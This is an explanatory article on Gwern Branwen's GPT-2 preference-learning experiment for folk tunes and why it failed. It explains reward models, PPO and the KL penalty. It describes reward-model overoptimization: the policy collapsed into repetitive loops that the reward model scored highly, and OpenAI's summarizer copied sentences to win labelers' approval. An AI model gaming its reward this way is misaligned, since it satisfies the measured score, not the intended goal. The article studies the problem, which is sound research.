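# Gwern's GPT-2 preference learning experiment and how it exploited its reward model

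## The method and the models available in autumn 2019

Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, tried to make GPT-2 compose better folk tunes by rating its output himself. GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI had released in stages during 2019. Gwern used preference learning, in which people compare samples, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce samples that the reward model scores highly. The attempt failed. After 23 rounds and about 7,400 ratings, he preferred the tuned model's tunes to the original model's in only 93 of 210 blind comparisons, and training runs had repeatedly ended in near-identical, repetitive tunes that the reward model scored highly but a listener would reject. The method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later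 became standard in training chatbots.

### What next-word prediction leaves out

GPT-2 represents text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list of about 50,000. It learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. To generate text, it samples a token from its prediction, appends it and predicts again. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, his account of the project, Gwern treats this as imitation, with two common faults. The model has to copy mediocre examples along with good ones, so it produces average work. It also never trains on its own output, so it gets no practice at recovering when a sample goes wrong.

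Repetition was the most persistent problem. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, Gwern's write-up of his earlier work with verse, includes a sample about the sea that starts out passably, then shuffles "With a love that never will" and "With a sorrow never still" for dozens of lines. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, made such loops rarer, but they still occurred with some settings. Beam search, which searches for a highly probable overall sequence, could make them worse.

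Gwern could already steer a model by putting the author's name in front of each training text and then prompting with the name he wanted. He doubted that this would work with "5 stars" as the prompt, because quality is a subtler property than authorship. A reward model seemed more promising because it scores a complete sample. He thought it would easily learn to penalize a token that occurs twenty times in a row ("how hard could it be", he wrote), but the training runs later contradicted this.

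### Poems and folk tunes

Gwern had two specialized versions of GPT-2. Both started from the smallest model, which he calls GPT-2-117M although it has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). He made the poetry version in February 2019 by retraining that model on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books. In October he and Shawn Presser repeated the training with cleaner formatting and added contemporary poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. He tried to improve this model with ratings before he turned to music.

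The music model dates from the same weeks. *GPT-2 Folk Music* describes how Gwern took up an older project by the researcher Bob Sturm, who had trained an earlier type of network on tunes from The Session, a website for Irish traditional music. Gwern trained GPT-2 on the same collection, 48,064 transcriptions in ABC notation, a plain-text format that Chris Walshaw developed and many folk musicians use. Almost any ABC tune fits within the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once, whereas recorded sound runs to hundreds of thousands of symbols.

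One of the model's own tunes shows how the format works. The field definitions follow Walshaw's *The ABC Music standard 2.0* (2010), and the reading of the notes follows his introductory article *How to understand abc … the basics* (2010).

- `X:1` is a reference number, which has to come first.
- `T:AlongtheMourneShore` gives the title.
- `M:3/4` sets the meter, three quarter notes to the bar.
- `L:1/8` makes the eighth note the unit of length.
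- `K:G` names the key, G major, and ends the header. Everything after it is music.
- `DGA|"G"B3AG2|"Bm"(dB3)AB|` holds the opening notes. The three letters before the first bar line are an upbeat of three eighth notes. In the next bar `B3` lasts three eighths, `A` one and `G2` two, which adds up to a full bar of 3/4. Capital letters stand for the octave that starts at middle C and small letters for the octave above. The letters in quotation marks are chords for an accompanist, and the parentheses mark a slur.

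The title has no spaces because Gwern had removed them all. His first ABC model kept putting stray spaces into its tunes, and the program that converts ABC into playable music gave warnings about such tunes or rejected them. Hundreds of ratings against the faulty samples did not fix the problem. Presser suspected that the cause was GPT-2's token list, which OpenAI had designed for English, where spaces fall between words, and that the model might be unable to write the correct sequence. The music did not need the spaces, which between notes affect only which notes share a beam on the printed staff. Gwern deleted every space in the collection with a one-line change and retrained, and the new model regularly wrote tunes that converted without a warning.

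In December Gwern and Presser enlarged the collection to 205,304 different tunes with material from ABCnotation.com, and he found the results "quite pleasant", although every generated title he checked came from the training data. He had settled for a less thoroughly trained model because longer training on The Session produced tunes that overlapped heavily with the originals. Preference learning therefore had to improve on a model that could already write acceptable folk music.

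### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. For text this can take millions of judgments, far more than people will give. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, proposed a way around this. People watched pairs of short clips from simple video games and simulated robots and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices and could then supply as many judgments as the training needed.

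OpenAI applied the idea to written language in September 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) began with an ordinary language model, the reference model, and had it write four continuations of the same opening text. A paid labeler picked the best. Showing four at once let labelers compare more continuations for each opening they read. The researchers asked for a choice instead of a numerical score because people in early trials had struggled to score consistently.

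The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a continuation y of an opening x. Training adjusts it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. If c is the continuation that the labeler chose, the quantity to minimize is

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, c) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

where the sum runs over all the options and E is the average over all the comparisons. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign.) The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. With only two options, c and a rejected d, it simplifies to

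1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, c) − r(x, d))))

which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. Each item has a score, and the difference between two scores sets the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives one tune a score of 1.0 and another 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the listener will choose the first tune is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. If the listener chooses it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the listener chooses the other tune, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17 and the correction to the scores is more than twice as strong. A reward model that had learned nothing and scored all tunes alike would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged, so Ziegler and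 colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples.

The next stage trains a second copy of the language model, the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has the policy write a batch of samples, collects their rewards, and makes the better-rewarded samples somewhat more probable while limiting the size of each step. In these experiments it went through two million samples, with at most 60,000 human choices behind the scores. The reward for each sample is

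R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities of the continuation under the policy and the reference model, respectively. The second term is the KL penalty. Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One style task had a target of 6 nats. At that distance, a typical sample is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, a difference of a quarter of a nat for each of the 24 tokens. OpenAI's released settings for this task, reproduced in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, started β at 0.15. With that β, a sample at 6 nats would lose 0.9 points, nearly one standard deviation of the reward model's scores.

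The penalty keeps the policy's samples varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also helped define the style tasks, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. The best possible policy under the penalty gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). As the penalty's weight β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to whichever continuation has the highest score, however strange it is.

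Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the penalty. The reward in that test came from a product-review classifier, not human ratings, and the policy had to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. It answered every passage with almost the same string, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. A separate bonus for varied output made the samples differ a little more, but they were still gibberish.

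Since the same β led to quite different KL values from one run to the next, some of the runs adjusted it automatically:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the policy's KL divergence is 9 nats and the target is 6, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling the penalty therefore takes about 35 updates in a row, so the controller handles slow drift better than a sudden jump.

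### What OpenAI had achieved with it

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that 5,000 comparisons were enough to tune the model's style. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain, and collecting fresh ratings while the policy was changing did not help. The judgments came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows a good fit to the labelers, but not that the labelers measured the right thing.

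Their summarization results support the warning. After training with 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied, lifting whole sentences in 98% of cases for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts, though the researchers themselves thought the human summaries were better. The labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check and unlikely to be inaccurate. The reward model learned the labelers' shortcut of favoring copied sentences, and the policy learned to copy as a result.

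Labels for matters of taste were also noisy. Two of the researchers judged the same sets of four samples and agreed on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Folk tunes are at least as much a matter of taste, and neither 5,000 nor 60,000 was a reliable estimate of how many ratings they would need.

The published results came from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, but the public code Gwern could download ran only the 124-million version and covered only the simple case in which all the ratings exist before training starts. A known weakness of that case is that the reward model is trained only on the reference model's samples, so its scores may be unreliable once the policy writes differently. OpenAI had tried gathering ratings continuously during training, but found the system hard to debug and the quality of the labels hard to control. Ziegler and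 colleagues recommended working in batches instead: collecting ratings, training the reward model, training the policy against it while it stays fixed, then repeating the cycle with ratings of the new policy's samples. Gwern followed this method, expecting that a policy would occasionally fool the reward model and that his ratings of the offending samples would fix the problem before the next round.

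## Setting up the experiment and rating the samples

Gwern began with the poetry model in late October 2019 and gave it up after a few rounds. Poems took a long time to rate, and each one failed in its own way, often in its meaning. A reward model learns from faults that recur across many comparisons, so it would learn little if, for example, one poem changed its subject halfway through and the next contradicted its own opening.

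Ziegler and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with summaries. A summary might be accurate but repetitive, or readable but wrong, and a labeler comparing four flawed summaries had to decide which flaw mattered most. Even careful labelers struggled to do this consistently. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a sample, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. Gwern could not use this approach because the released code could learn only from choices between samples.

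In *GPT-2 Folk Music*, Gwern recalls that preference learning seemed to improve the tunes more than the poems, and he moved his effort to music. He then changed the starting model while he was still collecting ratings. His early music ratings were of tunes from the model that produced stray spaces, but the runs of late December and January used the model trained on the enlarged collection, which he had finished on December 7.

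### Fitting the code to two graphics cards

OpenAI's program ran on eight V100s, which are data-center graphics cards. Gwern had two Nvidia 1080 Tis, gaming cards with 11 gigabytes of memory each. The program needed far more memory than that. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), engineers at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, reconstructed the program. They could run the original only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each. It ran out of memory on a single card and on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. The only suitable cloud machine they found cost about $31 an hour.

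The program needed so much memory because it had no gradient accumulation, a technique for processing a batch in small portions and adding up the corrections before updating the model. Without it, the whole batch has to fit on the GPUs at once. Gwern's samples were also much longer than OpenAI's, so he had to use very small batches.

| Setting | OpenAI's style tasks | Gwern's music runs |
|---|---|---|
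| Graphics cards | eight V100s | two 1080 Tis |
| Opening text | up to 64 tokens | none, only a dummy prefix |
| Length of each sample | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Samples per comparison | four | two |
| Samples per PPO batch | 512 in the released code, 1,024 in the paper | 18 |

Longer samples make the learning problem harder. The reward model scores each sample only once, at the end, so PPO has to divide the credit among 256 token choices instead of 24. It does this using the value head, a second output of the policy that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. A token gets credit if the outcome is better than estimated. PPO also has to learn these estimates during the run, from the same few samples.

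Small batches make each update less reliable. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an average over 18 tunes has more than five times the error of an average over 512. OpenAI's code also rescales the rewards by their spread within each batch. With only 18 scores, one tune with an extreme score can greatly change that spread, which changes the size of the update for all the others.

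The change from four samples to two suited the music. Gwern's tunes had no shared opening, so comparing four at once would have saved him no reading. A listener also has to hear tunes one after another and remember them, without being able to glance back and forth as a reader can with four short texts.

The totals are harder to compare because Gwern chose between two samples at a time, while OpenAI's raters chose among four. A choice between two carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among four at most two. OpenAI's 5,000 comparisons for a style task could therefore hold up to 10,000 bits, while all of Gwern's hand ratings could hold up to roughly 7,400. He had rated more comparisons than OpenAI needed for its style tasks, but he had not necessarily given his reward model more to learn from.

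### A rule about periods

A rule OpenAI had written for English prose also hurt the first music runs. A 24-token continuation usually breaks off mid-sentence, which makes it awkward to judge. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed labelers only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text at that period. During PPO training, the program gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in that range. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation of "end of sentence" and chose it because it was easy to build into the training loop.

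The rule was still active when Gwern switched the program to music. ABC notation rarely contains periods, so every tune received −1. The program ran the reward model on each tune but then overwrote the result.

With the score fixed at −1, the reward formula becomes

R(x, y) = −1 − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

and nothing in it depends on how good the music is. The only part that still varies is the KL penalty, and a policy minimizes that by staying identical to the reference model. More ratings could not have helped. The bug was also easy to miss, because a constant reward is a perfectly valid input to PPO and does not stop the program. Only after the rule was gone could the ratings have any influence on the tunes.

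### One round, from samples to retraining

Each round began with a file of tunes from the current policy. Gwern's rating script took them two at a time and converted them to sound. It used abc2midi to turn the ABC text into MIDI, a list of notes with their timings, and TiMidity to play the notes with recorded instrument sounds. Gwern listened to both tunes and typed in his choice. The script stored the two tunes as lists of tokens, with a number marking the winner. He then retrained the reward model with the new ratings included, trained the policy against it, and sampled the next file of tunes.

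Gwern spent about ten seconds on each tune and rated about 200 pairs an hour. At that pace, 7,429 hand ratings would have taken about 37 hours, not counting the time for training and repairs.

Most tunes last longer than ten seconds. "AlongtheMourneShore", the example in the previous section, has 16 bars of three quarter notes, so at 120 quarter notes a minute it lasts 24 seconds without the repeat marked at its end. A choice made after ten seconds still counts as a judgment of the whole tune, including any part Gwern never heard.

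Some evidence suggests that judging samples by their openings need not ruin the ratings. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that, in the datasets used to train chatbots, the signal that distinguishes preferred responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. But a tune can open well and then get stuck in a loop, and repetition was the fault Gwern most wanted to remove. Ratings of openings do little to teach a reward model to penalize loops that start later.

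When Gwern could not choose between two samples, he entered the pair twice, with a different winner each time. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a draw, but two opposite ratings push the difference between the scores toward zero. If the scores differ by 0.8, one rating has a loss of 0.37 and the other 1.17, for a total of 1.54. If the scores are equal, each rating has a loss of 0.69 and the total is 1.39, the lowest possible.

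Gwern was the only rater, which avoided the disagreement between labelers that had troubled OpenAI. On the sentiment task, two of OpenAI's hired labelers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time. But Gwern's reward model could learn only one person's taste, from quick judgments made over many hours.

### Ratings that nobody made by ear

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern gives a total of 25,508 ratings, of which he had made 7,429 by hand. The other 18,079, or about 71%, were auto-ratings, which his script entered without playing anything. It did so in two situations:

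- If a tune was broken, so that it could not be turned into playable music, the other tune won.
- If a tune matched an entry on a blacklist of degenerate tunes from earlier runs, the other tune won.

These rules saved a lot of time, because a policy that writes invalid notation needs correcting and nobody has to listen to a file that will not play. Gwern had previously made such decisions himself. With the model that produced stray spaces, he refused to pick a tune with faulty notation even if it sounded better than the other one, because he did not want to reinforce the fault. Some of his ratings were therefore based partly on syntax.

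He later worried that the auto-ratings had taught the reward model syntax instead of taste. High overall accuracy could hide this problem. Suppose a reward model detects every broken or blacklisted tune but can't predict which of two other tunes a listener would prefer. It would get the 71% of comparisons decided by the script right, and half of the remaining 29% by chance. Its overall accuracy would be about 85%, which would look excellent for predicting taste, even though the model had learned nothing from the 37 hours of listening.

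The auto-ratings do not outweigh the hand ratings indefinitely, however, because a comparison corrects the reward model less as the model's predicted probability of the right answer rises. Once a broken tune scores three points below a sound one, that probability is about 95%, and the correction is only a tenth as strong as it was when the scores were equal. From then on, the reward model learns mostly from the hand ratings.

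Rescaling the scores to a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples causes a subtler problem. If some of those samples are broken, the gap between broken and intact tunes accounts for much of that variance. The difference in score between a dull tune and a good one is then small, so the policy gains little reward by producing good tunes instead of dull ones.

### Possible faults in the published files

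Gwern published his rating script and an example of a stored rating, and these suggest two more faults. Both are inferred from the files rather than reported by Gwern, and neither has been shown to have caused the failure.

One is in how the script handles broken tunes. It has a branch for pairs in which both tunes are broken, but an earlier condition always matches those pairs first, so the script records the second tune as the winner.

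This probably did limited harm. The reward model scores each tune separately, and its input does not include the tune's position in the pair, so it cannot learn to favor the second position. As long as the order within pairs was arbitrary, each false win went to one of two bad tunes at random. On average, the false wins act like ties, although they add noise and inflate the number of auto-ratings.

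The format of the stored ratings could matter more, because it differs from that of the samples the policy writes during training. In the example, a dummy prefix stands where OpenAI's code expects an opening text. The tune starts with GPT-2's end-of-text marker, spelled out in ordinary characters although the model has a single token for it, and ends with filler tokens that bring it up to the required length. The policy's samples begin with `X:` and contain no filler, because, as Hugging Face found, OpenAI's code keeps sampling to a fixed length even after an end-of-text token. When a tune ends early, the policy starts another one in the remaining space.

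The ending matters because the reward model calculates a number at every token and the program keeps only the last one as the score. In a stored rating, the last token is filler after a complete tune, whereas in one of the policy's samples it is whatever comes 256th, perhaps a note in the middle of a bar. If the other ratings resemble the example, the reward model learned to score tunes from one kind of ending and then had to score them from another.

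How much this matters depends partly on which token is used as filler. OpenAI's code masks its special padding token so that the output at a padded position repeats the output at the last real token. With that token as filler, the score in a stored rating would effectively come from the end of the tune. The code doesn't mask ordinary tokens, so if one of them were the filler, the score would come from the filler itself.

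OpenAI's own style tasks avoided this mismatch because the rule about periods cut the policy's continuations the same way as the ones labelers had rated, and the program padded the rest. A tune has no equivalent cutting point unless the program looks for the end-of-text token, as OpenAI's later summarization code does. That code stops sampling there and reads the score at the token just before it.

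The average scores in Gwern's logs would not have revealed the problem. The program rescales the scores using samples in the same format as the policy's, so those samples' scores would look normal even if their ranking had little to do with Gwern's choices. A direct check would be to put a few hundred hand-rated pairs into the policy's format and count how often the reward model still gives the higher score to the tune he picked.

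## What the training runs produced

A typical run went normally for several thousand steps and then collapsed, when the policy stopped writing varied tunes and wrote near-identical copies of one bad tune. In the first rounds this happened within about 3,000 steps, a few hours into the run. Later runs, whose reward models were trained on more ratings, sometimes lasted until step 9,000, and one took about 30 hours to reach step 8,000. Each step updated the policy on 18 tunes, so it had written between 54,000 and 162,000 tunes by the time it collapsed. OpenAI's runs went through two million samples, and Ziegler and colleagues reported no collapses as long as the KL penalty was on.

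Not all of the 23 rounds got that far. Some runs crashed, Gwern killed others by accident, and he stopped a few when he saw signs of trouble, such as a sharp fall in the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are).

### The degenerate tunes

Most of the collapsed samples in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* start with a plausible header, giving a title, a meter and a key. Then the music gets stuck:

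- `c/2c/2c/2c/2c/2`, from "MollySeven", is the C above middle C in eighth notes. It goes on until the sample runs out.
- `d/e/f/d/e/f/e/c/|`, from "MollyRankin's", is a single bar that the tune repeats over and over.
- `G2G2G2G2G2G2|G2G2G2G2G2G2|`, from a tune called "Polonäs", is a single note again, this time with regular bar lines.

The looped bar in "MollyRankin's" contains eight eighth notes, which exactly fill a bar of 4/4. A reward model that had mostly learned to detect broken notation would not penalize it, and copying a correct bar is a safe way to produce another. Some collapses don't fit this explanation. In one sample, the header breaks off after two fields and is followed by line after line of the letter g, which is neither music nor valid ABC.

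Gwern mainly hoped to get rid of repetition, but the reward model scored loops highly, so PPO made them more and more probable. The tuned model ended up writing little except loops, which the original model had produced only occasionally and by accident. If the reward model had scored loops like any other tune, training would not have favored them.

Gwern's blacklist shows how narrowly the reward model learned from corrections. The published version has roughly 165 snippets from degenerate tunes, such as `EDEDEDEDEDE` and `|EDDD|EDDD|EDDD|`, and many are slight variations on each other. In a script comment, Gwern notes the small reward model's "apparent inability" to learn that exact repetition is bad in general.

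The blacklist was narrow too, because it matched only fixed strings. For example, none of its entries matches the looped bar from "MollyRankin's". Gwern thought of a more general test that would compress each tune with gzip and reject any that shrank too much, since repetitive text compresses well. He never got around to adding it.

### One counterexample a day

After a collapse, Gwern rated the run's distinct samples and began the next round. This fixed that loop, but a day or two later the new run would collapse into another, often only somewhat different. He had the impression that the reward model was slowly improving and that the loops were becoming more complex, and the longer runs are consistent with this. But each run gave him only a handful of useful bad examples, because nearly all its samples were the same by the end.

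He also tried to speed this up. In an online discussion in 2020, he recalled deliberately letting the KL divergence go high to see which bad tunes the policy would find and to train the reward model on them. The policy kept finding tunes that differed only slightly, and the extra examples did not seem to help.

Researchers now call the general problem reward-model overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts how Gao and colleagues studied it in 2022 with a simulated human. A large "gold" reward model made the comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from them. Because the gold model could score any sample, the researchers could track its score throughout training. The small model's score almost always kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then often fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem but did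 not remove it. Gwern had neither advantage, since his reward model was the smallest GPT-2 and he had only a few thousand ratings, made by ear.

A later test of the same cycle suggests that Gwern's repeated rounds were a reasonable response. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a simulated human, collecting comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. Overoptimization tended to shrink from one round to the next, although a little remained after the fourth in every variant. For most variants, the gains tailed off after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Gwern also pooled his ratings, and his published settings start the policy from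 the untuned folk model.

Gwern's runs, however, were still collapsing after 23 rounds. Unlike him, Wolf and colleagues took their comparisons from another neural network, whose preferences may be easier for a reward model to learn than a person's taste in music.

### How one tune can take over

The formula for the best possible policy under the KL penalty helps explain the collapses. It gives each tune y a probability proportional to

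ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The logarithm of a tune's weight is log ρ(y) + r(y)/β, so a high score can offset a very low probability under the reference model.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ordinary tunes all score 0 and together have nearly all the probability under the reference model, so the logarithm of their combined weight is 0. A single looped tune scores 5, which is five standard deviations above average. Its log-probability is −30, which means the reference model would write it about once in ten trillion samples.

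| β | 5/β | Log weight of the loop | Loop's share of the best policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16.7 | −13.3 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.20 | 25 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.15 | 33.3 | +3.3 | 97% |
| 0.02 | 250 | +220 | practically 100% |

At OpenAI's starting β of 0.15, the loop outweighs all the other tunes combined by 28 to 1. At Gwern's 0.02, the ratio is about 10^95 to 1. The loop goes from negligible to dominant within a narrow range around β = 5/30, or about 0.17, so a small change in the penalty or the score can determine whether it dominates.

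A log-probability of −30 is plausible for a loop that fills a whole sample, because repetition is easy to predict once it has started. Suppose the header and the first few repeats lower the log-probability by 20 nats, and the reference model then gives each further token of the loop a probability of 95%. The next 200 tokens lower it by only about 10 more. A varied tune stays harder to predict, and at half a nat per token its 256 tokens would lower the log-probability by 128 nats. The high probability of loops also fits the earlier finding that beam search can make repetition worse.

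OpenAI's code applies the KL penalty token by token, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction. The policy incurs most of the penalty as it enters the loop. After that, the policy and the reference model assign similar probabilities to the next token, so each additional repeat adds almost no penalty.

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, but PPO may take a long time to get there. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the best possible reward in one of their tests, and their policy was still well short of it after two million samples. Gwern's policy would also have had to reach a one-in-ten-trillion tune in stages, with slightly more repetitive tunes earning slightly higher scores along the way, because such a tune was too unlikely to turn up by chance.

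A better reward model might not have kept the tunes varied. The reward model scores each tune separately, so only the KL penalty discourages a policy from writing its highest-scoring tune every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single output to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change.

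*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in a small experiment that models can lose variety even when the reward contains no mistakes. The tiny models chose each token based only on the previous one, and the reward depended only on whether the output was valid. With β at 0.02, models trained from eight different starting points produced valid output 99.6% of the time on average, but the output had almost no variety. In Gwern's runs, the policy also lost variety, and the one tune it settled on was bad.

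### Weaker and stronger penalties

Gwern lowered the starting β from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the KL target from 6 nats to 25, because OpenAI's settings seemed to him to punish departures from the reference model so harshly that the policy could not explore. His target was still stricter per token than OpenAI's. OpenAI allowed 6 nats over 24 tokens, or 0.25 per token, while Gwern allowed 25 over 256, or about 0.10. If he had kept the target at 6, his policy would have had only about 0.02 nats per token.

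For a loop, though, the total KL divergence matters more than the rate per token, because most of it comes at the start. In the example above, a policy that wrote only the looped tune would have a KL divergence of 30 nats. A policy that wrote it 85% of the time and ordinary tunes otherwise would meet Gwern's target of 25. With a target of 6, the loop could make up only about 22% of the samples.

Gwern went back to stronger regularization, since Ziegler and colleagues had not reported his problem. The runs still failed, but now the training curves showed a long steady stretch and then a single abrupt collapse, rather than the gradual "double bounce" he had seen with the weak penalty.

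The automatic adjustment of β may have been too slow to prevent either kind. In the code that Hugging Face reproduces, the largest possible change per step is

0.2 · n / 10,000

where n appears to be the batch size: with the paper's batches of 1,024 samples, n/10,000 comes to about the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues give in their formula. For the released code's batches of 512, β can change by 1% per step, and it takes at least 68 steps to double. With Gwern's batches of 18 it can change by only 0.036%, and doubling takes about 1,900 steps. To get from 0.02 back up to 0.15 would take some 5,600 steps at full speed, by which time the early runs had long since collapsed.

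The controller needs about 35,000 samples to double β in both cases. But the policy changes at every step, whatever the batch size, so Gwern's policy went through 28 times as many updates as OpenAI's for the same change in β. He had cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of the value in the released code, and this offset part of the difference.

The controller also lowers β while the KL divergence is below its target. If it was still on in the runs with the stronger penalty, 3,000 steps below the target could have reduced β from 0.15 to about 0.05, leaving little penalty to hold the policy back once it found a loop. That would produce a long steady stretch followed by a sudden collapse, but Gwern did not test this conjecture. Alternatively, the collapse could have been sudden because each high-scoring loop makes the next one more likely.

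Later studies found mixed results for KL penalties. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, but PPO with a reward model trained to score unfamiliar answers cautiously did better without it. This suggests that the penalty mainly makes up for a reward model's overconfidence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward.

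A stronger penalty can also reduce performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a larger KL coefficient delayed collapse in training on mathematics problems, but gave much lower accuracy than its own method. The reward in that work did not come from a model of human taste, so the result is only loosely comparable to the long steady stretch in Gwern's training.

Adjustable β has become less common. Lambert's course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a return to small fixed values, and often to no KL penalty at all when a program can check the answers. Such checks are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but none exists for judging whether a folk tune is good.

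### The blind test

Gwern stopped his last run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse, and compared the resulting model with an untuned one. A modified version of his rating script played him one tune from each model in random order and recorded which model he chose. He listened to each tune for up to 20 seconds, twice as long as in his ordinary ratings.

Gwern preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44%, although he reports 46% on his page. The 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 51%. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in nine, so the test does not show that tuning made the tunes worse. It does rule out a large improvement. A gain like the one in OpenAI's style tasks would have meant more than 180 wins.

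The interval accounts only for sampling error in 210 pairs, all judged by Gwern, and other listeners might have chosen differently. If anything, his judging should have favored the tuned model, because the reward model had learned from his choices. After months of listening, he might also have recognized patterns in the tuned model's output, which would have weakened the blinding.

Gwern also sampled the two models with different settings. For the untuned model, he used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. For the tuned model, he used a temperature of 0.95, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely but does not by itself exclude any. Nucleus sampling had broken OpenAI's program when he tried it. An unlikely token can spoil a tune, so the settings may have helped the untuned model a little. It is also unclear which untuned model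 he used. He calls it the "117M ABC spaceless baseline", which could mean the model trained on The Session alone or the one trained on the enlarged collection, which was the tuned model's starting point.

His informal impression was also that the tuned samples were not a clear improvement, whereas removing the spaces from the training data had made an immediate difference. He thought preference learning had made repetition less common, but the blind test recorded only which tune he liked better, not how much the tunes repeated.

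## Gwern's explanations and proposals, and what later work found

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern blamed the reward model and mainly suspected that he had too few ratings for it to learn his taste. He also regretted comparing unrelated tunes and never tuning the training settings. He came to think the method was wasteful too, and sketched three replacements. Later research suggests that the size of his model mattered at least as much as the number of ratings.

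### Too few ratings, or too small a model

OpenAI had used 60,000 comparisons for summarization, a task that a policy can do fairly well by copying. Gwern guessed that music might need 1 to 10 million. At two ratings a minute, a million would take a labeler 8,333 hours and cost about $83,000 at $10 an hour. He thought volunteers could supply the comparisons. AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game built on GPT-2, had recorded more than 100 million turns within two months of its launch. But he had not wanted to involve the public before he knew the method worked.

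OpenAI's next project allows a rough estimate of the effect more ratings would have had. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons, and checked how often each model predicted a labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

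Gwern's model, with 124 million parameters, and his 7,429 hand ratings fall just below those ranges. The table applies the same rates to his experiment, which is a large assumption because the study used summaries rather than folk tunes and had far fewer than a million ratings.

| Change to Gwern's set-up | Doublings | Estimated gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 ratings | 3.0 | 3.3 points |
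| 1 million ratings | 7.1 | 7.8 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.4 | 6.1 points |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 5.8 | 10.4 points |

By this estimate, making the model ten times larger would have helped nearly twice as much as collecting eight times as many ratings. Gwern's two graphics cards did not have enough memory for a model that large. He used the smallest GPT-2 so that reasonable batches would fit, and even the 345-million-parameter version left room for only one comparison at a time.

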